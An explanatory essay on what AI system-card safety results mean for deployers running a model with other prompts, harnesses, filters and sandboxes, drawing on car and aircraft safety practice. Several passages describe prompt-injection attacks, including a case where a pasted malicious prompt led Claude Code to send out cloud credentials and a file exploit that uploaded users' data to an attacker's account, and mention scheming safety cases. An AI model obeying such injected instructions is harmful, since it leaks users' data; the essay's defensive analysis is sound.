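# What AI system-card safety claims are worth to deployers who run the model in a different software stack

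## What a system card tests and what surrounds a model in use

An AI company publishes a system card with a new model to report what the model can do, how the company tested its safety, which safeguards surround it and which weaknesses remain. Google DeepMind calls its version a model card. System cards have no standard form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose language model released that July, runs to more than 190 pages and covers weapons knowledge, hacking, harmful requests, the model's behaviour as an agent and its welfare. Other companies publish a short summary and put the detail elsewhere.

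Many readers of system cards are deployers, meaning anyone who builds or runs a product on a model that another company, the vendor, trained. The vendor always tests a particular configuration, which consists of a model version and its settings, instructions, tools, filters, permissions and monitoring. A deployer may run the same model version with almost everything else changed. For example, a hospital that runs Claude Opus 5 in its own patient chat uses the model Anthropic tested without the chat app Anthropic tested it in.

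### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, and one message contains hidden instructions to forward internal correspondence to a stranger. Anthropic uses much the same example to explain prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in content that an agent reads while doing a task. Whether the correspondence leaves the company depends on several layers, of which the model is only the lowest.

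The weights are the numbers that training fixes. They determine how the model tends to react to the hidden text when nothing else intervenes, and safe behaviour that comes from the weights alone is model-level safety. Many models also have settings that control whether they reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, treats the amount of effort as something for the developer to calibrate. Settings can also affect safety results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, the company generally treats its results for GPT-5.5 as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more parallel computation, but it tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially change the risk.

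The operator of a product can also place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's messages. Anthropic's system prompt for claude.ai, its consumer chat app, includes instructions on how to handle conversations about self-harm and which eating-disorder helpline to name. When other software calls the model through an API, or programming interface, the model has no such instructions unless the deployer writes them.

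A model only produces text, so another program, called the harness, has to fetch the emails, give them to the model, detect tool calls, such as a request to forward a message, and carry them out. Vendors have their own harnesses (Claude Code is Anthropic's for programming), but deployers often write different ones.

The vendor may also run further checks on its own servers. In many of its products, Anthropic runs probes, small detectors that inspect tool results (here, the fetched emails) before the model acts on them. In some, it adds a classifier, a separate model that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attacker has to get past both. Other checks examine the user's request. For example, Anthropic's launch announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

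If the model follows the hidden text and no filter catches the call, the damage still depends on permissions and on the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent works. These determine, for example, whether the assistant can send mail, whether a person must approve it, and whether the process can reach the open internet. In its system card for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI classes sandboxing and network access as product-level mitigations and safety training as model-level.

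Monitoring comes last, and some of it happens after the event, when it can lead the vendor to close an account or repair a filter but cannot retrieve the correspondence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring of all tool-using work in the model's external deployment for misalignment, meaning cases where the model itself oversteps.

### Four routes to a model

People use a model through the vendor's app, the vendor's API or a cloud platform that resells access, or they run the weights on their own machines. The table shows the usual arrangement for each route, but a contract or the rules for a particular model can change any cell. The cloud column varies most.

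| Layer | Vendor's app | Vendor's API | Cloud platform | Self-hosted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Vendor's | Vendor's | Vendor's | Vendor's, unless the deployer retrains or compresses them |
| Settings | Vendor chooses, with some options for the user | Deployer chooses | Deployer chooses from what the platform offers | Deployer chooses |
| System prompt | Vendor's | Deployer's, or none | Deployer's, or none | Deployer's, or none |
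| Harness and tools | Vendor's | Deployer's, unless it adopts the vendor's | Deployer's or the platform's | Deployer's |
| Vendor-side safeguards | Yes | Some, depending on model and account | Varies; the platform may add its own | None |
| Permissions and sandbox | Vendor's, partly set by the user | Deployer's | Deployer's, often with platform controls | Deployer's |
| Later monitoring | Vendor's | Vendor's for misuse of the API; deployer's for its own product | Varies | Deployer's only |

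Deployers on the API can overestimate or underestimate how many of the vendor's safeguards still apply to them. They lose the vendor's chat prompt, but filters on the vendor's servers can still stop their requests, which is why Anthropic's developer guide covers safeguard refusals. OpenAI evidently saw a gap here too, and updated the GPT-5.5 card on April 24, 2026 to add information about safeguards in the API.

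A deployer can self-host a model only if the vendor releases the weights. A self-hosted model runs without any of the filters on the vendor's servers. OpenAI offers a partial substitute in gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that label content according to a policy the deployer supplies. The deployer still has to write the policy, run the classifier and decide what happens to a flagged reply.

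### Finding the configuration behind a figure

The Opus 5 card is a good one to practise on because Anthropic discloses a lot in it but changes the tested configuration from chapter to chapter.

In the system card's introduction, Anthropic says that, unless otherwise specified, all evaluations used the final snapshot (the version saved at the end of training) and included safeguards. "Safeguards" may mean little more than safety training here, because Anthropic has just contrasted the ordinary model with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards, and it later describes that version as having reduced harmlessness training. The statement therefore does not establish that the production filters were running, and in much of the card's testing they were off.

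| Test in the Opus 5 card | Model version | Prompt and tools | Vendor-side safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking capability | Final snapshot | Benchmark's own environment | Off |
| Resistance of the cyber safeguards to attack | Earlier snapshot | Attacker calls the model directly, up to 400 times | On |
| Harmful requests | Final snapshot | API without a system prompt; claude.ai with a near-final prompt | Off |
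| Malicious use of Claude Code | Final snapshot | Claude Code's prompt and standard tools | Off |
| Covert influence campaigns | Helpful-only variant | Simulated social media platforms | None |
| Prompt injection benchmark run with the security firm Gray Swan | Final snapshot | Coding, computer-use and tool-use scenarios | Off |

There are good reasons for most of this. Anthropic switches the filters off in the hacking tests to learn what the model could do if the filters failed. The scores therefore measure the model's capability and don't show how a product on sale behaves.

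The tests in the second row used an earlier snapshot of the model. Anthropic argues that its safeguards "generally operate equivalently across model snapshots" and says it is confident that the results represent the final model. This is plausible for a filter that works apart from the model. However, an attack succeeds only if the filter lets it through and the model then complies, and whether the model complies may change between snapshots. A probe that reads the model's internal activations also depends on the weights that changed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an outside comparison of eight companies, also addresses which version was tested. It notes that the final rounds of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, used the released version.

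Anthropic states the most important qualification for deployers at the start of the harmlessness chapter, away from the tables. The results exclude "real-time probes and offline monitoring and investigation". They are reported in two columns, one for the API without a system prompt and one for claude.ai. The API figures pool runs with thinking on and off, while the claude.ai figures come only from runs with thinking on, so the system prompt is not the only difference between the columns. A typical deployer fits neither column because it uses a system prompt other than Anthropic's.

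It helps to start from the number and read outwards, through the caption, the surrounding text, the opening of the chapter and finally the default in the introduction. Where these differ, the statement nearest the number applies. Some settings appear in only one place. Anthropic ran one bias test with thinking off, but discloses this only in a sentence above the results. For several of the hacking charts, it states only in the caption that the safeguards were off. If no statement specifies the version, settings, prompt, tools or filters behind a number, the deployer should treat whatever is missing as unknown.

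Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, follows the same pattern. The agent tests in Claude Code and computer-use settings again exclude the additional production safeguards, and the influence-campaign test again uses a helpful-only variant. The card also includes a summary by METR (2026), an independent evaluator that tested the model through API access over ten business days. METR studied how far the model could speed up AI research, and it states that it did not try to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. The presence of an outside test in a card therefore does not mean that the evaluator endorses the rest of the card.

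For Fable and Mythos, the product name identifies the configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents them as "two configurations" of one model, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November release. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the newest card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the more permissive safeguards on Mythos as the only difference. A Mythos test result therefore applies to the same weights a Fable customer uses, but with different filters.

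The gap can show up in ordinary work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a personal blog post, paddo (2026) points to a 5.1-point difference between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Anthropic attributed the difference to the cyber safeguards in a footnote. The surrounding product can also interfere with a test. Mowshowitz quotes a passage on biology from the 5.2 card in which teams working with Mythos reported significant operational problems. Anthropic linked these to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's ability.

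### How other vendors report

OpenAI is more consistent than Anthropic about stating, alongside a test, which safety layer was missing. In the GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, it says it ran the tests on challenging harmful requests without system-level safeguards. It ran the jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round the model's refusals, on the main model alone, without the classifiers it uses in production. For the deception tests, it removed the developer prompt that all its own products carry, which also makes those tests closer to an API deployer's situation. But it kept the protections for minors in place for the tests for users under 18. OpenAI also reports results for a set of simulated office tasks both with and without a policy telling the agent when to ask for approval.

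Anthropic says more than OpenAI about what developers should add. In its chapters on child safety, self-harm and eating disorders, Anthropic encourages those who build on the API to apply safeguards comparable to its own system prompt wherever vulnerable users may be present. This advice is scattered but specific. OpenAI offers no comparable advice in its chapters on model safety and robustness. It identifies which layer was absent during testing but leaves developers to work out the consequences themselves.

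A deployer who relies on a figure from a system card should also note the date they read it, because the card can change. OpenAI edited the Astra card on three dates in September 2026, and on one of them it revised the card's health scores because the earlier runs were misconfigured.

xAI, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), names its configuration in one sentence: the company tested the model in single-agent mode unless it states otherwise. It also offers a multi-agent mode, so a customer who uses that mode has to check each figure for an exception.

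Google DeepMind spreads the information over several documents. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) is meant to provide essential information on limitations, mitigations and safety performance, while its *Frontier Safety* page refers readers to separate safety reports for the full results. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company hopes that its disclosures will help developers build responsibly on the model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complains that the Gemini 3 Pro card mentions tests without giving the results. He adds that Anthropic's 150-page card does the same in places.

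*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* places Meta's documentation of its Muse Spark model among recent reports that rest on thresholds, scorecards, outside evaluations and release procedures. These bear on whether Meta should release the model, but none of them by itself identifies the prompt, tools or filters used to produce a given result. Anthropic had the same problem when it compared Claude with rival models, including Muse Spark, on the Gray Swan benchmark. It tested the rivals through their public endpoints, which it said "may or may not include additional safeguards".

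### The measures

The harmless response rate is the share of single harmful prompts for which the model's reply did not facilitate the harm. For Opus 5, Anthropic measured it across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The appropriate response rate is the share of conversations in which the model behaves appropriately in every turn. In these conversations, another model plays a user who follows a written script of aims and tactics. Each risk area has its own grading rules, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores across areas.

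Compliance measured per message can be much higher than compliance measured per conversation. For its simulated mental health conversations, OpenAI reports the share of assistant messages that comply with policy. If 95% of messages comply and failures are independent, about 60% of conversations with ten assistant messages contain no failures (0.95 to the tenth power). OpenAI also cautions that it built these tests from hard cases, so their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

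Attack success rates can be similarly misleading, because a rate can mean either the share of individual attacks that work (by attempt) or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attack works (by scenario). The Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 5 card has 1,130 attacks over 28 scenarios. If exactly one attack succeeded in each scenario, the rate would be 2.5% by attempt and 100% by scenario.

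Vendors often report something in between, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p*, that would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Real success rates rise more slowly. Anthropic found that a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The formula would give about 38% within 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0%, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others and extra attempts on the hard ones add little. A deployer therefore cannot calculate a fifteen-attempt figure from a one-attempt figure alone. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the model reacts, may do better than either figure suggests.

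The margin of error, the ± after a score, covers chance variation from testing a limited number of cases, but not differences caused by changing the configuration. On multi-turn election conversations, Opus 5 scored 91% (± 4%) on the API and 91% (± 5%) on claude.ai. The difference between the two scores is zero, give or take about 6 points (the square root of 4² + 5²).

Two configurations can have identical scores and still behave differently. Before testing whether they are equally safe, a tester must set an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that will count as no meaningful change. The tester can claim that they are equally safe only if the whole plausible range of the difference fits within that margin. The election result would pass with a margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 3. With the smaller margin, the tester would need more conversations before making the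 claim.

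## Three views of what a deployer may rely on

To learn whether two configurations are equally safe, somebody has to test both. Most deployers read the system card before they have tested anything, so they have to assume how far its results apply to them. Under the model view, training puts most of the safety into the weights, so the card's evidence largely applies wherever the weights run. Under the configuration view, safety belongs to the whole configuration, so a result counts only for the one the vendor tested. Under the conditional view, which lies between these two, a result carries over if the vendor has written down the conditions it depends on, called its assumptions of use, and the deployer has checked that they hold.

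On the model view, a hospital that runs Claude Opus 5 in its own patient chat can use Anthropic's harmless response rate as a fair estimate of its own. On the configuration view, the hospital has no rate to rely on until it measures its own. On the conditional view, it checks which languages, prompts and kinds of conversation Anthropic's rate depends on, and compares them with how its patients will use the chat.

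### Trusting the weights

Firms seem to act on the model view more often than anyone argues for it. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of AI agents in small firms, treats it as the prevailing view: vendors publish safety evaluations, regulators ask about model validation, and firms ask which model is safest to adopt. Anthropic comes close to stating the view in *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for developers. It calls Claude "inherently resilient" to such attacks and presents further defences as ways to strengthen the developer's guardrails. It also says that it trains Claude to treat instructions inside tool results with "appropriate skepticism". A customer who calls the model over the API benefits from that training without doing anything.

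Deployers normally get the same weights through all four routes. If training has made refusal by far the most likely reply to a request for a nerve agent, a system prompt about hotel bookings should not change that. Vendors also sell one model for chat, programming and office work, which gives them a strong reason to train behaviour that holds across different settings. Because trained behaviour comes with the weights, a deployer cannot forget to include it, as they could forget to switch on a filter.

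Some figures support this view. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results for Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded on roughly 0.1% of single attempts and in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. An independent study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), found that two of three common harness designs left average safety scores within two percentage points of the bare model's.

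However, Anthropic holds the model view with reservations. Its engineers write that protection in the model layer will never be fully effective and so "can't stand alone". They also count system prompts, classifiers and probes as part of that layer, so the post doesn't show how much of the 0.1% comes from training. The developer guide recommends that deployers screen users' messages and tool outputs with a smaller model, limit what the agent can reach, and attack their own agent before launch.

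Even Claude's trained scepticism towards instructions in third-party text depends on where the deployer puts that text. Anthropic tells developers to put it only in tool results, because that is where it trained Claude to distrust instructions. A deployer who pastes a customer's email into an ordinary user message may lose some of the protection, although the model's weights are the same.

Despite these reservations, the card gives a reasonable first estimate of how the model will behave, particularly in response to plainly harmful requests. The deployer adds defences in proportion to the harm a failure would cause.

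### Trusting only the tested configuration

Gringras argues that a direct API call with a fixed answer format is itself a context. If vendors optimise a model to behave safely in that context, its behaviour will fit that context, and a harness (or scaffold) that changes the context could expose the dependence. This is a hypothesis, since Gringras could not observe what the models were trained on. Gringras is firmer in advising that model-card scores for properties such as bias and truthfulness "should not be assumed to apply to scaffolded deployments", and that evaluators should test the model, prompt and scaffold as a single system.

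The reassuring average over six models is a poor guide to the one a deployer has bought. In the same paper, individual models moved in opposite directions on the same questions under one harness.

Gringras also points out that current APIs provide a single slot for the system prompt, which developers use for both safety instructions and harness setup. Developers cannot mark an instruction as safety-critical so that the harness cannot override it. A deployer could therefore copy a vendor's safety prompt word for word into an agent and still not know whether it will have the same effect.

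*Intent Drift at SME Scale* adds that evaluators specify their tasks precisely, because a test requires it, while a small firm may have "described the job in a sentence". In the study's data, the choice of model mattered far less than a configuration decision that the firm had probably never consciously made. If that holds more widely, a firm that compares system cards to find the safest model is focusing on the smaller of two risks.

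Meta takes a similar position as a vendor. In a Llama 4 model card passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that records technology platforms' policy clauses, Meta says large language models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation". Meta wants developers to run them inside a system with further guardrails, and supplies several, including the filters Llama Guard and Prompt Guard. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) had already described Llama models "as part of a broader system" and distinguished mitigations inside the model from those developers can add.

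Both companies' statements suit their business. Meta releases weights and cannot filter what happens on other people's servers, so it has reason to stress the developer's role. Anthropic sells access to a hosted model, so it has reason to call the model resilient. Anthropic's own products are perhaps better evidence than either company's statements, and they favour the configuration view, because Anthropic contains Claude differently in each of three products. In claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code works in a sandbox on a programmer's own machine and asks permission for riskier steps. Claude Cowork, made for office workers, runs code in a virtual machine, because its designers doubted that asking for approval would protect users who cannot read shell commands as it does those who can.

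Taken strictly, the configuration view would make a system card worthless to everyone except the vendor, and soon to the vendor too, because every new prompt creates a new configuration. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of the rules that govern groups of AI agents, largely accepts this. It says a deployer can still take from someone else's evaluation "not the benchmark's numbers but the procedure itself", which the deployer reruns in its own environment and repeats after any change to the model, prompt, resources or rules. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing finished applications, takes a milder view, presenting application tests as a complement to the vendor's evaluations. It also warns that such tests could inadvertently shift the burden of testing away from the vendor.

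### Writing down the conditions

Carmakers and aircraft builders faced this problem long before AI companies did, because they buy components from suppliers who do not know which vehicle a component will end up in. Like the configuration view, *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, treats safety as a property of the whole system. But it keeps the supplier's evidence, which the configuration view discards, and attaches conditions to it. A contract pairs assumptions *A* about a component's surroundings with guarantees *G* about its behaviour, and the supplier promises *G* only if *A* holds.

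A component's contract can be strong or weak. A strong contract, ⟨*A*, *G*⟩, covers every system in which the supplier intends the component to work, so its assumptions *A* mark the limits of proper use. A weak contract, ⟨*B*, *H*⟩, adds a guarantee *H* only in systems that meet an extra condition *B*, such as a particular setting. Language models have rough equivalents of both. Meta comes close to stating a strong assumption when it says that it has not safety-tuned Llama 3.1 for languages beyond those in its model card, and that developers who extend the model to others are responsible for doing so safely. A refusal rate that a vendor measured only with thinking switched on is more like a weak contract, because a deployer who switches thinking off can infer very little from it.

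The international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, ISO 26262, has a name for a component built this way: a safety element out of context. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association, explains how it works for software. The supplier guesses what safety requirements a future car will impose, develops the component to meet them and assembles the evidence. It then hands over a safety manual that lists the assumed requirements and the surroundings it took for granted. The carmaker works from the other end:

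1. It derives safety requirements from its own vehicle and compares them with the ones the supplier assumed.
2. It checks that its vehicle satisfies every applicable assumption of use.
3. Where something does not match, it rejects the component or adds safety measures of its own.
4. It deals separately with any requirement the component was never meant to meet.
5. It follows the safety manual and justifies any departure.

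ZVEI warns that a buyer can easily overlook this effort when deciding whether to use such a component.

An example elsewhere in the guideline, a steering column lock, shows why the surroundings matter. The lock must never engage while the car is moving, and its software gets the speed from another control unit over the car's network. If the reported speed is zero on a motorway, the wheel will lock even if the lock's own logic works as written. Part of ZVEI's remedy is within the lock, where the software accepts a reading of zero only after checking that the message arrived intact. But the signal must also reach the lock at the standard's highest integrity level, and the lock's designers have to request that from the people who build the rest of the car, which in effect makes it an assumption of use.

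The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes a stricter record-keeping method in *Reusable Software Components* (2004), an advisory circular it still lists as active. The method is one voluntary way to reuse software, such as an operating system, in several aircraft. Under the circular, airborne software has to meet a list of objectives from an industry standard, DO-178B. For each objective, the supplier records whether it seeks full, partial or no credit, what it assumes, what evidence it has and what work remains for the company that installs the software. Full credit means no work remains. If the installer breaks an assumption, it loses the credit for that objective.

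Some work nearly always remains for the integrator. The FAA notes that a supplier typically cannot do the integration tests, or the timing and memory analysis, for an aircraft it has never seen. The agency issues an acceptance letter for a component only after approving a product that contains it, and emphasises in the letter that acceptance in one project "is not approval in any other project".

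A deployer can borrow the format. Entries for two results in the Opus 5 card might look like this, with the condition about tool results taken from Anthropic's developer guide:

| Result | Credit | Assumptions of use | Work left for the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless response rate, API column | Partial | Final snapshot; no system prompt; single messages; the seven tested languages | Test with its own prompt, in longer conversations and in any other language it serves |
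| Attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark | Partial | Final snapshot; tasks similar to the 28 scenarios; outside text arrives in tool results | Plant hidden instructions in its own documents and tools, and test again |

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 39 seconds after its main engine received the command to ignite. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

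One part of that software aligned the system before launch and served no purpose after liftoff. On Ariane 4, it still kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

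The alignment software calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 4's flight path kept the value below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, so the value exceeded it and the conversion failed.

The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error, because its writers had in mind random hardware faults, which a backup can cover for. But the backup ran identical software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

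Engineers had looked for this type of error years before. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety, which was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4. The project partners agreed to the decision, but the board found no direct justification for it in the source code. The assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody had both the assumption and the trajectory in front of them.

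Whole-system testing might have caught the error. The project tested the unit rigorously on its own but used a software stand-in for it in simulations of the complete flight, partly because it considered the unit already qualified. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for the substitution but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that a component's own tests, or its service on an earlier rocket, had validated it. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

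This case counts most against the model view, because an unchanged component with a clean record failed on its first flight in new surroundings. The board's recommendations draw on both alternatives. It asked reviewers to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and check it against the restrictions on each piece of equipment, and it wanted specifications and test requirements to include trajectory data. It also called for complete simulations before every mission, with as much real equipment as feasible, and did not treat the written list of assumptions as a replacement for these tests.

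### Safety cases for AI

The nearest AI equivalent of the supplier's file is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers do not share) because it lacks the necessary stealth or awareness of its situation.

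*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how hard it is for an outsider to use a safety case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised its clear structure but could not tell what it covered. DeepMind had not said whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its harness, memory, tools and guardrails. It limited the claim to "internal deployment" but, despite having about 185,000 employees at the company, did not say which teams would use the model or who would oversee them. It also left "severe harm" undefined, so for their review the team defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

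In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) then tried to use the case as a customer would. They invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write its product code. They treated DeepMind's document as the safety case for a component, much as a carmaker treats a safety case from a supplier.

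DeepMind's claim did not fit RobotCorp's situation. DeepMind could take Google's own oversight of its staff and systems for granted, but RobotCorp has no such oversight. The threshold for harm was also too high. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. Read with the $1 billion threshold, DeepMind's claim could be true and still allow a loss a hundred times larger than RobotCorp would accept.

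The team could not make a case for using Gemini throughout the company, so it narrowed the plan to a coding agent for the product developers and designed extra controls around it. It also decided to invest in more controls and evidence instead of deciding to deploy. Barrett and colleagues conclude that vendors should provide component safety cases for their customers, and report that frontier developers do not currently do so. Their trial shows that comparing assumptions can expose a mismatch before any testing, but it was a role-play with little real evidence about the new controls, so it cannot show that the method prevents accidents.

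### Can the list be complete?

A serious objection to all this is that any list of assumptions for a language model will omit some, quite possibly the ones that matter. Ariane's hidden assumption was that a value stays below 32,768, and once somebody writes that down, anyone with the trajectory can check it. A language model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can state the full range of inputs over which that behaviour stays safe. For example, one harness that lowered safety scores in Gringras's tests also stripped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before they reached the model. Few people would have thought to list "the model can see the options" as an assumption of use.

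Anthropic has run into the problem with its own product, Claude Code. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a malicious prompt with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences are built around the user's intentions, so they depend on the user not passing on an attacker's words. Anthropic says it had missed this risk.

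*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) puts the objection more generally, arguing that safety cases, which were designed for mature technical systems, lose value when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. The paper leaves open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as frontier AI.

Defenders of the conditional view can reply that safety engineers never had complete lists of assumptions either. Šljivo and colleagues admit that capturing all the safety-relevant information in formal contracts is not reasonable in practice, and they allow informal assumptions alongside the formal ones. The Ariane engineers had the full source code and still got one variable wrong. An incomplete list can still show that a claim does not carry over, because one broken assumption is enough. If the hospital's patients write in a language that Anthropic never tested,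 Anthropic's figure does not cover them, whatever else is missing from the list. But if every listed assumption is satisfied, the hospital has learned only that it knows of no obstacle, and it still has to test.

A vendor can also add to its list of assumptions over time. The FAA has suppliers keep a record of everyone who uses a component, and expects the parties to share reports of problems in service. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on strengthening AI safety cases, recommends attention to a system's capabilities throughout its life. If a vendor added each new assumption a customer found, later customers would have a better list than earlier ones did.

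A deployer can also rely less on the model's behaviour and more on the systems around it, which, unlike that behaviour, have a specification. As Anthropic's engineers point out, credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker, so a deployer can prevent such leaks without predicting what the model will do.

These lists have gaps too. Claude Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An outside report showed that a malicious file could carry an attacker's API key and hidden instructions, and that Claude would then upload the user's files to the attacker's account through the permitted address. The filter checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. This gap had a definite fix, which a tendency in the model's weights rarely has.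 Anthropic added a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token.

The reply therefore works well for permissions, network rules and filters, where a deployer can state a condition and check it. It works less well for the model's own behaviour, where a card deserves at most something like the FAA's partial credit. There, the conditional view leads to much the same conclusion as the configuration view, that the deployer should test. The two views still differ over how much testing is enough, which depends on facts about particular models.

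### Where the facts come in

One such fact is how much the vendor's system prompt raises the model's scores. If the model scores about as well without the prompt, that supports the model view, and an API customer loses little by not having it. If the score drops sharply, the prompt is an assumption of use, which a deployer may be able to satisfy by writing a comparable prompt.

The probes and classifiers built into a vendor's products are harder for a deployer to replace than a prompt. When a vendor reports a very low attack success rate, the deployer needs to know what the rate would be without these defences, especially if its agent reads outside text.

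When a new harness changes a model's safety scores, the direction of the change matters as well as its size. If a given harness design lowered every model's scores by a few points, deployers could subtract that amount from the card's figures. If it makes one model safer and another less safe, no single correction works for every model, and each deployer has to measure its own combination of model and harness.

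Whether a safeguard carries over to a different software stack is mostly a matter of record, since a given filter either runs on a given route or does not. Someone who trusts the weights may not care much which safeguards carry over. But a deployer who wants to check assumptions of use needs to know this first, because a claim that depends on a filter does not hold where the filter is off.

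## How much of the safety comes from the vendor's system prompt

Anthropic reports two columns of harmlessness scores for Claude Opus 5, one for the API without a system prompt and one for claude.ai. Comparing them gives a rough idea of what a deployer loses by building without Anthropic's chat prompt.

The single-turn test covers 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. In the multi-turn tests, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, generates the scripted user's messages, which are meant to steer the conversation towards harm. A conversation fails if it contains even one inappropriate reply.

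| Test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai | Failures, API and claude.ai | Do the ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, single-turn | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 3.66% and 1.46% | No |
| Disordered eating, single-turn | 96.89% (± 0.56) | 99.67% (± 0.25) | 3.11% and 0.33% | No |
| Child safety, multi-turn | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) | 14% and 1% | No |
| Suicide and self-harm, multi-turn | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) | 31% and 10% | No, but only just |
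| Election integrity, multi-turn | 91% (± 4) | 91% (± 5) | 9% and 9% | Almost entirely |
| Suicide and self-harm, multi-turn (Fable 5) | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) | 42% and 4% | No |

Without the prompt, Opus 5 gave a harmful answer to 3.66% of the harmful requests, 2.5 times the rate on claude.ai. The difference is 2.2 points, give or take 0.2, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. In child safety, failures rise from 1 in 100 conversations on claude.ai to 14 in 100 without the prompt. The fourteenfold ratio is unreliable because the true claude.ai rate could plausibly be anything up to 3%. The self-harm ranges, 60–78% and 81–99%, don't overlap, but the difference is 21 points, give or take about 13, so claude.ai's advantage could be modest or very large. On elections, claude.ai shows no sign of an advantage.

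A deployer who looked only at single messages would miss much of this. On single-turn child safety requests, Opus 5 scored 100% in both configurations, and on self-harm it scored 99.28% without the prompt. The problems appear in multi-turn conversations. For example, Opus 5 assumed that a request to research grooming tactics was well meant and supplied detail that an abuser could use, though it refused once later messages made the harmful intent clearer.

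Some of the faults are also fairly mild. In the self-harm conversations, Anthropic's reviewers found that Opus 5 wrote overlong replies to people who were struggling, speculated about diagnoses and suggested substitutes for self-harm whose value clinicians dispute. They saw these faults mostly when the model had no system prompt, and found that it still refused most requests that could facilitate self-harm. A score of 69% therefore does not mean that Opus 5 helped people hurt themselves in 31% of conversations, although a hospital would not want the milder faults either.

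On claude.ai, the better scores come with more needless refusals. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of benign but sensitive requests on the API and 0.47% on claude.ai. Per 1,000 requests of each kind, the claude.ai configuration prevents 22 harmful replies and adds about 4 needless refusals. It therefore prevents more harmful replies than it adds refusals only if more than roughly 15% of a product's sensitive requests are harmful, and few products get that much abuse. Most operators would still accept the trade because a harmful reply usually does far more harm than a refusal. A drug-information desk for nurses might not accept it.

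### What else differs between the two columns

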